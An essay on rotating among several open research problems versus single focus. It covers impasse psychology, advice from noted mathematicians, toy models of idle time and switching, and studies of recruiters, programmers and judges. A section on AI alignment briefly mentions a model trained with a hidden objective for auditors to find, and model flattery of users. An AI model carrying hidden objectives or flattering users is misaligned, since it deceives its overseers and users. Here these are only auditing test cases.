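# Working on several open research problems in rotation, or staying with one

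## What it means to rotate between problems, and what it is for

Researchers who work on open problems spend much of their careers stuck. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Stumped*, a recorded lesson on problem solving, calls this "the natural state of a research mathematician". Suppose a researcher has had no usable idea for six weeks. The methods she knows have failed, and everything she thinks of is something she has already tried. She can work on something else for a while and then return, or she can stay, on the view that hard problems are solved only by people who keep working after the obvious ideas have run out.

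Most advice on rotating between problems comes from personal habit. In *Research Delays* (2012), a post on the American Mathematical Society's blog for graduate students, a student at Western Kentucky University passed on what two professors did when they got stuck. The algebra professor kept several problems going at once, and when he had done all he could on one, he moved to another and came back later. The analysis professor closed every book and note related to her problem and read something completely different instead of turning to a second problem, and the reading sometimes gave her a method she could use.

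His habit is *rotation*, which means keeping a small set of problems under active work and moving between them, intending to return to each. A *switch* moves working time from one problem in the set to another. *Single focus* means giving nearly all research time to one problem until the researcher solves it or abandons it. The usual example is Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for six years, as *Carrying a Dozen Problems* (Rickard, 2023) recounts. Many researchers fall in between, with one main problem and a smaller one for bad weeks.

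### Being stuck

An *impasse* is a stretch in which a researcher has no next step on a problem that seems worth taking. People are not very good at noticing when they are in one. Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015), in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, gave 129 people a cross of matchsticks that forms five squares and asked them to make four equal squares by moving three sticks. Participants had 15 minutes, and the software recorded every move. The psychologists counted participants as at an impasse when they sat idle or kept repeating old moves. They also gave 87 of the participants a button to press whenever they felt stuck. Participants pressed it no more often during the idle and repetitive stretches than at other times. Most participants also went in and out of impasse several times, unlike in the textbook account, which describes a single block followed by a flash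 of insight.

Matchstick puzzles differ greatly from research problems, but they are easier in one respect, because the software told participants after every third move whether they had the answer. If people misjudge their own impasses even with that feedback, "switch when you are stuck" is a harder rule to follow than it sounds. Research impasses also last far longer. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a philosophical paper, describes impasses lasting anywhere from a fleeting moment to years.

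One cause of impasse is *fixation*, which means being stuck on an unhelpful approach because it keeps coming to mind first. *Preventing fixation* (Gauselmann and Tempel, 2024) explains that misleading ideas can be more closely linked to the problem in memory, or more active, than the ideas that would solve it. Psychologists often study this with the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links three others. For "cake", "blue" and "cottage" the answer is "cheese", but someone who has already thought of "birthday" may find that it keeps coming back. In the five-square puzzle, most people assumed without noticing that the figure had to stay in one piece. In research, the unhelpful approach is probably a favourite method, which the researcher tries first and keeps trying because it worked on the last few problems.

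*Incubation* is improvement on a problem after a period of not working on it. According to Dodds, Ward and Smith's *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, the psychologist Graham Wallas popularised the word in 1926 as a name for the time away itself. Defining it as improvement is more useful because it leaves open whether a given break did any good. *Transfer* is the use of an idea, tool or result from one problem on another, as when the analysis professor found her method in unrelated reading. If incubation were the only benefit of leaving a problem, a holiday might serve as well as a second problem. But transfer requires something from the other work, so the choice of that work matters.

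### Three things that resemble rotation

Multitasking within the hour is the closest practice to rotating between research problems, and it has a bad reputation. A University of Groningen blog post (2017) listed distraction, errors and forgetting among the effects that earlier studies had tied to switching between tasks. The same post reported newer experiments by Lu, Akinola and Mason in which people who switched between tasks came up with more creative solutions than people who did not. Parsons and colleagues successfully replicated that work in 2025, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *"Switching On" creativity*. None of these findings applies directly to someone who spends three weeks on a problem before moving to the next.

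Someone who changes fields for good doesn't return to earlier problems, as someone who rotates does. A chemist who alternates between two topics for thirty years switches constantly but ends up where she began, while a colleague who changes fields once, at forty, ends up somewhere else. *Become a better you* (2021), a study of scientific careers, measures change of direction separately from switching between topics for this kind of reason. It finds that change of direction is associated with a rise in a scientist's impact, but this finding isn't evidence for rotation.

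Rotating between problems means working on each in turn, which differs from keeping a list of dormant favourites that take up no working time. Rickard quotes the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's recollection that the physicist Richard Feynman advised keeping a dozen problems in mind, mostly dormant, and testing each new trick against all of them. People easily confuse the two practices. For example, a reader of Khovanova's *Conway's Recipe for Success* (2010) said that the first point of the mathematician John Conway's advice on choosing problems reminded them of Feynman's dozen.

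### Claimed benefits and harms

Advocates of rotation claim four benefits. The researcher is rarely idle, because when she has no next step on one problem, she usually has one on another. Her morale holds up better. When she returns to an old problem, she brings fresh approaches because she is less fixed on her earlier ones. Ideas from one problem may also help her with another.

The American Computing Research Association makes the morale argument in its advice to supervisors. Its *Should students work on a single problem or multiple problems?* points out that in theoretical work any single idea may go nowhere, and that a second, related problem "can mitigate frustration". It also suggests pairing an open-ended problem with something concrete, such as an implementation or an experiment, and having the student alternate between the two until one emerges as promising. Rotation here is a way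 to find the problem that deserves single focus, which is a more modest proposal than rotating for a whole career.

There is little quantitative evidence that rotating between problems helps. In *Solution to Writing Obstacle No. 25*, the writing coach Wendy Belcher cites work by Robert Boice for the claim that scholars with several writing projects under way do better than scholars with one. She guesses that this is because they can switch when stuck, but it is at least as likely that people who write easily take on more projects. Finishing an article also differs from finding a proof, because a writer halfway through an article generally knows what remains to be done.

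On the other side stand three harms. The most tangible is lost context, or *switch cost*: the time and quality lost in leaving one problem and getting back into another. Its size depends on how long a stay lasts. If it takes three working days to rebuild the picture of what failed and why, a researcher who switches every ten working days spends 30 per cent of her time on re-entry, and one who switches every sixty spends 5 per cent. (The three days are invented; for some problems an hour would do, and for others a month.)

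Shallow work is a risk of rotation that is harder to see. A researcher with four problems can take each to the point where the standard methods stop working and never get further on any of them. Rotation can also become a way to avoid a hard problem. The hard problem is unpleasant, the new one is not, and on the day of the switch a sensible break and an evasion feel much the same. John Schulman, a machine-learning researcher, warns about switching too often for related reasons. The benefits of switching appear within days, as relief and a page of new notes, whereas the main loss from leaving too early is a result that never arrives, which nobody can trace to a particular week.

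### Seconds, months and years

The evidence on this comes from three time scales, and much of the confusion in the advice literature comes from using evidence from one time scale to settle questions about another.

Breaks in laboratory experiments usually last seconds, minutes or, at most, hours. Dodds and colleagues reviewed 39 such experiments. In a typical design, by Kaplan, people spent two minutes listing what would happen if everyone lost the ability to read and write, took a thirty-minute break, and then listed for two more minutes. Three and a half hours counts as a long break in this literature. The earliest experiment, from 1938, is an exception. It gave people two to three weeks, which the reviewers call "exceptionally long", but nobody told them to stop working on the problem in the meantime. The strength of laboratory experiments is that the experimenter decides who takes a break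 and who carries on, so a difference between comparable groups can be attributed to the break. Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found a positive effect overall, which was larger for open-ended idea generation than for word puzzles.

Studies of working life cover days to months. Gable et al. (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, asked 72 theoretical physicists and 113 professional writers to report their most important creative idea each evening, for two weeks in one study and one week in another. Participants rated the ideas again three or six months later. Among the physicists, 21 per cent of these ideas in the first study and 22 per cent in the second came while they were dealing with a different work problem. For the writers, the figures were 10 and 13 per cent. This is about the most direct evidence on rotation so far, but it is only suggestive.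 To tell whether rotation helped, we would need to know what share of the working day the physicists spent on other problems. If it was a fifth, the ideas came in proportion to the hours spent.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, used publication records to study switching over years among 3,420 physicists, each with at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. For each physicist, they linked papers that shared a reference, used an algorithm to sort the linked papers into clusters, and treated each large cluster as a topic. They counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers were on different topics. The most productive tenth switched less than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more after that. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Other studies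 disagree on whether the correlation between switching and performance is positive or negative, and *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) lists findings of both kinds as contradictory correlations.

Results from laboratory puzzles may not hold for research problems. A fixation caused by an experimenter's misleading clue is minutes old and can fade in minutes, but an approach that a researcher learned as a student and has defended in print may well survive a month away. A puzzle fits on one screen, so returning to it takes no effort, and laboratory findings therefore don't address the main objection to rotation, which is the effort of returning to a problem. People solving a puzzle also know that a solution exists, while researchers working on an open problem may not.

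Publication records are limited in a different way, because they include only work that ended in a paper. They omit a problem that someone worked on for three years and then dropped, along with whatever she did on the side. Moving between two open problems within one topic doesn't count as a switch, however often a researcher does it. The order in which papers appear also depends partly on referees and co-authors. Zeng and colleagues' late-career finding may partly reflect senior physicists with large groups, whose names go on papers across several topics because their students work on those topics.

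### Why impasses can be long in AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Alignment researchers can stay stuck for a long time, for two connected reasons. Many of the field's questions have no agreed formulation, whereas a mathematician stuck on a conjecture at least knows what to prove. Many also have no test for whether the work is making progress. Sam Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, contrasts alignment with the design of model architectures, where everyone agrees to improve one score, which measures how well a model predicts text. He then imagines an alignment researcher trying to explain her aim to an outsider. She backs away from each concrete goal the outsider suggests, such as stopping a model from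 flattering its users, because it is only a test case for the general solution she wants.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes the difficulty of alignment research to the lack of direct feedback. A team can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it, adjusting the training and repeating. For alignment, the true signal is whether a deployed system takes a harmful action its developers did not intend, and nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then must judge what the results imply. The paper lists deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing, as a researcher at an impasse must, among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

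*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and holds that precise measurement of alignment is impossible, since a benchmark would need the true objective written down. That seems too strong for much present-day work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, notes that people can still check what current models do by reading it, but lose that ground truth when a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual research, which has to rely on "just thinking about it". Long impasses are most likely in conceptual research and in work aimed at future systems, though this is an inference from how the field works,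 since nobody seems to have timed them.

Not everyone regards the lack of a metric as a defect. Replying to Marks, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that bad metrics are worse than none, that a confusing field ought to leave newcomers unsure what to work on, and that great researchers can tell for themselves how good their work is. Marks agreed about bad metrics but defended his own proposal as a good one. Ngo's standard is hard to meet for a researcher in her sixth week of being stuck, who has to judge for herself whether her approach will never work or is only slow. Marks counts the difficulty of deciding whether to continue a project among the problems with the present situation, and says that by default the only clear signal comes after publication, from how well people receive the paper.

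Building a better test also takes time. One test case is a language model trained to have a hidden objective for auditors to uncover. Marks estimated that building it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, and guessed that a second of similar quality would take between six weeks and three months.

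## Which problems to carry, and how many

In January 2010 John Conway told Tanya Khovanova that his recipe for success was to work on six problems at a time, and she posted his advice on her blog. He reasoned that someone who gets stuck on her only problem may become depressed, and that having an easier problem to turn to cheers her up enough to go back to the difficult one. He did not claim that time away makes the difficult problem easier.

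Conway also thought that the problems should balance each other, so he gave each a role. The big problem is both difficult and important, the researcher's own equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Conway advised against spending all one's time on it, since that would probably lead to depression and no success, but he returned to such a problem now and then in case he had a new idea. The workable problem has a clear next step and, preferably, a lot of tedious work. The researcher can work on it for a week when she is stuck on everything else, or for an afternoon when she is tired. The book problem is whatever book she is writing, and when she doesn't feel like writing prose, she can work on the mathematics that will go into it. The fun problem can be chosen just because it is fun.

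Khovanova's post describes four roles for six problems and doesn't assign roles to the other two. A researcher is unlikely to get stuck on a problem in two of these roles. For example, a researcher with a clear list of tedious steps may be bored, but she knows what to do next.

Terence Tao described a looser version of the practice a few months earlier, when Kareem Carr asked him how he managed frustration (*An Interview with Terence Tao*, 2009). Tao said he usually has several things to work on. When he gets stuck on one, he writes up how far he got and turns to another, which may be as easy as a blog post about known mathematics. He comes back months or years later with more tricks and a fresh perspective, and often sees a way forward that he had missed. Tao's claim is stronger than Conway's because it covers progress on the problem as well as the researcher's mood.

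Tao chooses each day's work by how much energy he has, and he gave no number of problems to carry or list of roles for them. He said he usually can't concentrate for more than an hour or two at a time. For someone like that, a single hard problem would not fill the day even when it is going well, so there is a case for having some easier work too.

### One hard problem or two

In *Deep Habits*, a blog post from December 2014, the computer scientist Cal Newport recommends working on exactly two hard problems. He counts only what he calls undecidable tasks, a term he borrows from computability theory for work with no procedure known in advance, such as finding a proof or a plan to rescue a failing company. Having two gives him another to turn to when he is stuck on one or fed up with it. Two are also few enough for him to keep the pieces of both sorted in his mind, so that he may fit them together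 while driving or walking the dog.

Before Newport gives a problem one of the two places, he "primes" it by working out what a solution would look like, why the standard approaches fail, and which kinds of approach seem promising. Priming is ordinary work that he can schedule and finish.

Newport reports that he proves more when he works this way. He bases the number two on hundreds of hours of experimenting on himself, and gives no figures comparing two problems with one or three. One of his readers did worse after planning two such tasks, because hoping to finish both got in the way of finishing even the first. That reader now schedules a single hard task and keeps a list of routine ones for any time left over.

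Béla Bollobás sorts problems by difficulty in *Advice to a Young Mathematician*, a set of five short essays by Michael Atiyah, Bollobás, Alain Connes, Dusa McDuff and Peter Sarnak. He recommends that a mathematician have, at any one time, a "dream", a big problem she would love to solve but can't reasonably expect to, and some very worthwhile problems that she has a good chance of solving with enough time, effort and luck. Now and then she should also do problems that ought to be below her dignity, provided she is sure of finishing them quickly, so that they don't get in the way of the more important ones. The lowest tier is beautiful problems that are no longer research, which she does for pleasure and to stay inventive.

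Bollobás warns, partly with careers in mind, that aiming too high all the time can lead to long barren periods, which he thinks a mathematician may be able to withstand at some stage of life but should avoid at the start. For the big problem, he suggests that the mathematician promise herself a certain amount of time on it without expecting much, and then take stock. He also calls keeping a problem in mind all the time perhaps the most useful device there is, and cites Newton as someone for whom it worked. It is hard to see how anyone could do this with a dream problem and several worthwhile ones at once, though perhaps a mathematician can keep one in mind and work on the others only at the desk.

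Sarnak, who had supervised many doctoral students, also advises carrying a range of problems, although the editors were surprised by how little the five essays overlapped. He says even the easiest problem must be hard enough to be satisfying to solve. The hardest should be central unsolved problems, which the student returns to now and then from different points of view, partly in the hope of getting lucky. Sarnak therefore leaves out Conway's tedious problem and Bollobás's quick ones. The CRA's suggestion to pair an open-ended problem with an implementation or experiment is closer to Conway's advice.

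In the AMS's *Productive Procrastination* (2012), a graduate student describes liking to do even more things at once, eight in all. The student's list includes reading twenty papers, debugging code, checking on simulations, preparing slides and learning a new programming language. Only the last entry, "Try to Prove Something", sounds like an open problem. The student could work longer this way, because writing up results felt like a treat after an afternoon of failed coding. Some weeks, though, the student had to tell an adviser that they had made no progress on one topic or another, and the post warns of putting off the more challenging tasks indefinitely.

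Although Conway has six problems, Newport two and the student eight, each carries one or two on which they could be stuck for months, with easier work around them. Newport wants the back-up to be as hard as the first problem, while Conway wants it to be easier.

### How much idle time another problem saves

A small model helps to show what another problem can do about idle time. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher carries *k* problems, and on any given day each of them is blocked with probability *b*, independently of the others. She has nothing useful to do only when all *k* are blocked, which happens with probability *b*ᵏ. Each problem after the first also costs her a share *h* of her time, for keeping up with its literature, looking after its notes and getting back into its details. The productive share of her time is then

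(1 − *b*ᵏ)(1 − *h*(*k* − 1)).

The table gives this share at three overheads for a researcher who is stuck on each problem 60 per cent of the time (*b* = 0.6).

| Number of problems (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| *h* = 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| *h* = 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

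If each extra problem takes 8 per cent of a researcher's time, the second problem raises the productive share from 0.40 to 0.59. The third adds much less, the fourth adds almost nothing, and after that the share falls. Conway's six is the best number if each extra problem takes only 2 per cent, and Newport's two is the best if each takes 20 per cent. Both could be right about themselves, since Conway may have needed little time to keep a problem active.

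A second problem is worth having whenever *h* is below *b*/(1 + *b*). For someone stuck 60 per cent of the time, that threshold is 37.5 per cent, so a second problem can be worthwhile even when *h* is large. For someone stuck only a tenth of the time, the threshold is about 9 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the problems get stuck independently. In practice, the same obstacle often blocks several problems in a field. A mathematician may have three conjectures that would all follow from one better estimate, and an alignment researcher may have three projects that all need a way to tell whether a model is reporting honestly. If a single missing idea blocks every problem, extra problems only add overhead. With *h* = 0.08, the productive share falls from 0.40 with one problem to 0.37 with two, 0.34 with three and 0.30 with four.

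Most real sets of problems probably fall in between. Suppose a shared obstacle blocks everything on 40 per cent of days, and on the remaining days each problem has a one-in-three chance of being blocked by something of its own. The researcher is still stuck on each problem 60 per cent of the time, but her productive share is 0.49 with two or three problems and 0.45 with four. The second problem therefore adds about half as much as it did under independence.

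This makes the CRA's advice to choose a *related* second problem less obviously right. A related problem is easier to return to, and ideas may carry over, but it is also more likely to get stuck at the same time as the first. Conway's workable problem is almost never blocked, so it avoids this difficulty. One hard problem plus one workable problem gives a productive share of 0.92.

That figure makes rotation look better than it should, however, because the model counts a day of tedious calculation as equal to a day of progress on the big problem. Of the 0.92, only 0.37 goes to the hard problem, which is less than the 0.40 it would get from a researcher who carried nothing else. In this model, extra problems can never increase the time spent on the main one. They fill days that the researcher would otherwise lose, but they also take a little time from the main problem. If rotation helps with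 the hard problem, it has to do so through better morale, fresher approaches or borrowed ideas, none of which the model includes.

It also treats work on a blocked problem as worthless, which a defender of single focus would reject. Many impasses end only because someone keeps working on the problem for weeks. If so, days spent blocked are useful, and the figures in the first column of the table are too low.

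### More results, later

A higher productive share brings more results over a career, but it can also make each result take longer. Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, connects the two. When work arrives and leaves at about the same rate, the average completion time equals the work in progress divided by the throughput, the number of items finished per unit of time. A researcher who has four problems in progress and finishes two a year takes an average of two years on each. If she carried only two and still finished two a year, the average would fall to one year.

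She might not still finish two a year, because with fewer problems she has more idle days. The idle-time model gives a rough idea of the trade-off between total output and time per problem. Suppose each problem needs one year of productive work, she is stuck on each 60 per cent of the time, the overhead is 8 per cent, and she starts a new problem whenever she finishes an old one. Working on one problem at a time, she finishes 0.40 a year and takes 2.5 years over each. With two problems she finishes 0.59 a year, and each takes 3.4 years. With three she finishes 0.66 a year, and each takes 4.6 years. Over a long career, three problems give her about 65 per cent more results than one, but for a doctoral student with four years of funding, the time each problem takes matters more than the total number finished.

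She can shift most of the delay onto the second problem by ranking the problems instead of alternating between them. If she works on the second only on days when the first is blocked, the first takes 2.7 years and the second about 4.5. The average over everything she finishes must still be 3.4 years, but the problem she cares about most is hardly delayed. This somewhat supports the common arrangement of having one main problem and a smaller one for weeks when the main one is blocked.

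### Recruiters, programmers and engineers

Most detailed measurements of workload come from jobs other than research. They are useful because they replace invented numbers with real ones, but people in those jobs often stop work on a project for quite different reasons than researchers do.

Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne (2011), in *Information, Technology and Information Worker Productivity*, studied a mid-sized firm of executive recruiters, who find candidates for senior jobs, using five years of accounting records for more than 1,300 projects and ten months of email. Recruiters earn revenue when they fill a vacancy, so their output is easy to count. Output was highest when they carried a small number of projects at once. Beyond that optimum, recruiters who carried more projects had lower completion rates and brought in less revenue.

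The economists explain the rise by pointing out that recruiters often have to wait for people to return calls or for clients to schedule interviews, and can work on another search in the meantime. As the number of searches grows, recruiters take longer to get back to each one and eventually lose track. According to the firm's chief information officer, people who take on too many projects "can't tell one project from another".

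In the study, recruiters at the centre of the firm's email network brought in more revenue by carrying more searches at once, without being faster on each. But the firm may have given more searches to the people it trusted, so the study can't fully separate the effect of carrying more searches from the effect of being good at the job.

A recruiter's lull corresponds to the blocked day in the idle-time model. It has an outside cause, has little to do with the recruiter's other searches, and ends when someone calls back. Researchers have similar lulls while a referee reads a paper, a simulation runs or an AI agent works through a task, and the recruiter study is decent evidence for filling them with other work. It is weaker evidence about impasses, because researchers can't count on someone else to end them.

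Programmers look more like researchers, since they sometimes have no idea how to proceed. In *The Sky Is Not the Limit*, Vasilescu, Blincoe and colleagues (2016) followed 1,255 prolific developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and surveyed 128 of them. They measured how much each developer produced in a week, how many projects they worked on per day, and how evenly they spread their work. They found no drop in productivity as long as developers worked on four or fewer projects a week. Developers with many projects produced more if they worked on only a few on any single day. This fits rotation in blocks better than constant switching, although the longest period in the analysis is a week.

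The researchers had to decide what counts as one project. They merged code repositories that belonged to the same owner, reasoning that switching between related repositories probably takes less effort. In one developer's week, this turned nine repositories into four projects. Counting research problems involves the same difficulty, since three lemmas towards one theorem could count as three problems or one.

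A larger problem is that the sample included only developers with at least 500 contributions to at least ten repositories, and five years or more between the first and the last. This excluded anyone who had spent those five years on a single piece of software, or who had tried to juggle ten projects and given up. The finding that four projects a week does no harm is therefore about people who had already shown that they could work on many. The reason they gave most often for multitasking was also unlike a researcher's. Their projects depended on each other, so a change in one required work in another.

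Kohl, Vasilescu and Prikladnicki (2020) repeated the study with developers in industry in *Multitasking Across Industry Projects*. Changes of context shorter than three minutes had no effect on results. After longer ones, developers felt they had left the earlier task behind, and coming back was worse the larger the context and the longer the interruption. Both are large for research problems, which suggests that coming back to one would also be hard.

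The product-development consultancy TCGen puts the best load for engineers at about two projects, one large and one small, based on a curve showing how the share of an engineer's time that adds value changes as parallel projects increase from one to seven. Writers on management usually credit a finding of this kind to Steven Wheelwright and Kim Clark. TCGen's number agrees with Newport's, but like the recruiter, an engineer with spare time on one project is often waiting for something, such as a colleague's drawings or a test result. Engineers also compete for each other's time. *From Project to Process Management*, a 1995 study of product development, points out that most planning tools treat projects as independent, although in many organisations they draw on the same people. This is a bigger problem for the head of a laboratory than for a mathematician working alone.

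### Judges, and whether to finish one case first

The best evidence on juggling tasks comes from Italian courts. *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2015) compared judges who received the same workload and found that those who opened many trials at once took longer to complete their cases than those who worked through a few at a time.

Alternating between problems can raise the average time to finish them, even if switching takes no extra time or effort. Suppose a judge has two cases that need two hearings each. If she finishes one before starting the other, they end after two and four hearings, an average of 3. If she alternates, they end after three and four, an average of 3.5, because alternating delays the first case without speeding up the second.

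Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, then tested a different way of scheduling hearings in Rome's labour court of appeals. A case there usually needed two or three hearings, which judges scheduled one at a time, and each new hearing went to the end of the queue. A judge waited about nine months to see the same case again and saw more than 500 others in between, so she spent much of the next hearing rereading her notes. The researchers persuaded six judges to estimate how many hearings a new case would need and to schedule them all at the start, about six weeks apart. They compared these judges with 44 colleagues who kept the usual scheduling, over the five years before the change and the three years after.

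Before the change, the two groups completed cases at the same rate. Afterwards, the six judges completed 11 per cent more cases a day than the others, and their cases took 12 per cent less time (111 days). Litigants also appealed their rulings 3.8 per cent less often, which suggests that the judges had not become careless by working faster. Only six judges made the change, and the argument had already convinced them, but this is one of the few studies in which someone deliberately reduced the number of open tasks and measured what happened.

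Judges hardly ever get stuck the way researchers do, since they can hold the next hearing and sooner or later they rule. The Roman study is still useful for research because Bray and colleagues worked out when their advice applies. That depends on the *success rate*, the chance of solving a problem in the next unit of working time, given that it is still unsolved. In Rome, this chance rose with each hearing. The first hearing ended 29 per cent of the cases that reached it, the second 37 per cent, the third 45 per cent and the fourth 50 per cent. When the success rate rises with the work already done, a judge should stay with an open case until it is finished, because it is closer to the end than a new one. If the rate falls instead, and she forgets nothing between hearings, she should cycle through her cases.

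Bray and colleagues give an example of how the chance of finishing a case at its next hearing could fall. Suppose every case is either easy or hard, but no one knows which. Each hearing that fails to finish a case makes it more likely that the case is hard. An open problem seems similar, since a researcher who has failed for three months has learned, among other things, that the problem is harder than she hoped. Later, the problem may become more like an actual court case. Once she has a strategy for the proof and a list of lemmas to check, a roughly fixed amount of work remains, and each week brings her closer to finishing. If this is right, she should carry several problems while she is looking for a way in, and set the others aside once she finds one. The exception is Conway's workable problem, which is useful to her because it is there, unfinished, when she needs it.

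The court experiment can't test Conway's claim about mood, because the judges never saw a case twice in one month under either schedule. Bray and colleagues cite two studies on morale from other jobs. In one, bankers were more productive when their work varied from day to day, and in the other, waiters were more focused when they had more tables. Bray and colleagues caution that the amount of work, rather than its variety, could explain both results.

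### Does a problem get easier if she starts later?

A court case in Rome became harder to finish the longer it waited, because the judge forgot it. The programmer Mark Seemann makes the opposite claim about his own work. On his ploeh blog in February 2025, he defended having several tasks in progress against "one-piece flow", a lean manufacturing rule under which a worker finishes one item before starting the next. The rule assumes that a job takes the same number of days whenever it begins, but Seemann argues that in programming the effort depends on when the work starts. Someone who puts a problem aside and returns to it now and then may find a far simpler solution, and finish earlier than if she had started at once. He compares this to a 1944 science fiction story in which astronauts reach another star after 500 years and find it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster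 ships.

His evidence is his own experience. Once, when he was stuck on a programming puzzle, he went for a run, had a new idea within a few hours, and wrote the solution in about an hour. He designed much of AutoFixture, an open-source software project, while cycling to and from work, and tried out the ideas in the evening. Many of them failed. He also finds that what he learns on one task sometimes solves another.

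Seemann doesn't guarantee that a better idea will come, and says that a programmer has to work on a problem enough before it can. He too would recommend limiting work in progress in an organisation where everyone has dozens of tasks open and finishes none. Some of his own open tasks lie dormant for a long time, so they are more like Feynman's dozen problems than a rotation. Programmers also remember delays that led to a simpler solution better than those that led to nothing.

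Seemann and the Roman judges need not contradict each other. A judge who returns to a case after nine months has the same law and facts to apply but remembers them less clearly, so she gains nothing by waiting. A researcher may have learned a method in that time that did not exist when she left the problem. She will also have forgotten things, but Tao's habit of writing up how far he got takes little effort and protects against that. Bollobás also advises writing up partial progress, because people who have spent a long time on a problem, he warns, tend to underestimate how much progress they have made and overestimate how much of it they will remember.

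## When to leave a problem and when to come back

In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, written in December 2017 for a fellowship programme at OpenAI, Schulman (2020) says from experience that researchers more often fail by switching problems too often, and giving up on promising ideas, than by switching too little. He says this usually happens when another promising idea comes along during the long slog of getting the first one to work. He would try the new idea if it were quick to test and could bring a large gain. More often, he writes, its first results also disappoint, and it turns out to need as much sustained effort as the old one.

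In machine learning it is hard to know whether one has tried hard enough, because an idea that would work can fail completely over one wrong detail and look the same as an idea that will never work. Schulman therefore suggests that a researcher look back over several months of work. Many small dead ends are to be expected, but most of her time should have gone into projects that ended in something finished, such as a paper or a blog post. If she spent a substantial part of it on projects that she dropped for something newer before they had clearly failed, she should try harder to follow through. This test suits a field where a project takes months. It is less useful to a mathematician in the second year of a long proof, who would have no paper to show whether or not she should carry on.

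Schulman's own best-known work came from staying. As a graduate student he was trying to teach a simulated robot to run, using methods that adjust the robot's behaviour directly. Many researchers switched to a different method, Q-learning, after the AI company DeepMind used it to get results on Atari games. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it didn't suit his robot, so he carried on, and the algorithms he developed are now widely known. Success stories like his are easier to find, because researchers who stayed with a method that led nowhere are less likely to be asked for advice.

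He also suggests a compromise, which he had not tried himself: spending one day a week on something totally different from the main project. He compares this to epsilon-greedy exploration, a machine learning rule in which a program usually takes the option that has worked best so far and occasionally picks one at random. This would slow the main project modestly, so that ten weeks of work would take twelve and a half.

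### What ten fruitless weeks show

A particular researcher may be about to stay too long, even if most people switch too soon. A simple probability example, with invented numbers, helps show what her decision depends on.

Suppose a problem is either tractable, meaning that she can solve it with the methods she has, or intractable. At the start she thinks it is tractable with probability *p*. If it is, it yields at a constant rate λ per week, so the chance that it has still not yielded after *t* weeks is e^(−λt). She can then have failed for *t* weeks in two ways. Either the problem is tractable and she has been unlucky, which has probability *p*·e^(−λt), or it is intractable, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is tractable after *t* fruitless weeks is

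*p*·e^(−λt) / (*p*·e^(−λt) + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a tractable problem takes ten weeks to solve on average. Ten weeks without a result lower the chance that the problem is tractable from 0.5 to 0.27. Her success rate is λ times this chance, so it falls from about 5 per cent a week to 2.7 per cent.

Whether 2.7 per cent is low enough to leave depends on what else she could work on. Suppose a second problem is equally valuable and just as quick to solve if she can solve it at all, but looked less promising from the start, with *p* = 0.3. Her chance of solving it is initially 3 per cent a week. The first problem falls to that level after about 8.5 fruitless weeks, and she should then switch to the second. Failure lowers the second problem's chances too, so from then on she should alternate, giving each equal time, until she solves one.

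The result is very sensitive to λ. If a tractable problem of this kind takes 50 weeks on average, ten fruitless weeks only lower the probability that this one is tractable from 0.5 to 0.45. A researcher who says she has "got nowhere in ten weeks" therefore tells her colleagues little unless she also says how long she expected a solution to take, which is usually a guess for an open problem.

### What moves the date

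Small changes to the example can more than double the time she should stay.

| Change to the example | Fruitless weeks before the second problem is the better bet |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Getting into the second problem takes a week | 13.4 |
| The first problem is worth twice as much | 17.3 |
| The first problem is worth three times as much | 22.0 |
| The first problem starts at *p* = 0.8 | 22.3 |

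Switching takes a week of reading, which yields no solutions. Counting that week, her chance of solving the second problem averages at most about 2.1 per cent a week, and her chance on the first problem doesn't fall that low until the fourteenth week. If coming back would take another week, she has a further reason to stay.

Speed has the opposite effect. If the second problem would yield twice as fast, its rate is 6 per cent a week and it should come first, but only for a little over a week.

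The result changes more if λ is not constant. Many researchers say that they need weeks of immersion before they can think well about a hard problem. Suppose λ starts at zero and rises by 0.02 with each consecutive week of work, so that it reaches 0.1 after five weeks and 0.2 after ten. With *p* = 0.5, her success rate then rises for more than eight weeks, to about 5.6 per cent a week, before it falls as failures accumulate. If she leaves in the third week, she has worked through the slow start but misses the more productive weeks that follow.

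Frequent switching does particular harm here if she starts cold each time. If the problem is tractable, she has a 0.56 probability of solving it in nine consecutive weeks, but only 0.24 in three separate spells of three weeks. Bray and colleagues rely on the same kind of rising success rate when they advise judges to finish open cases first. No one knows how much immersion raises the success rate in research, and much of the disagreement between advocates of rotation and advocates of single focus is about this.

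### Search theory

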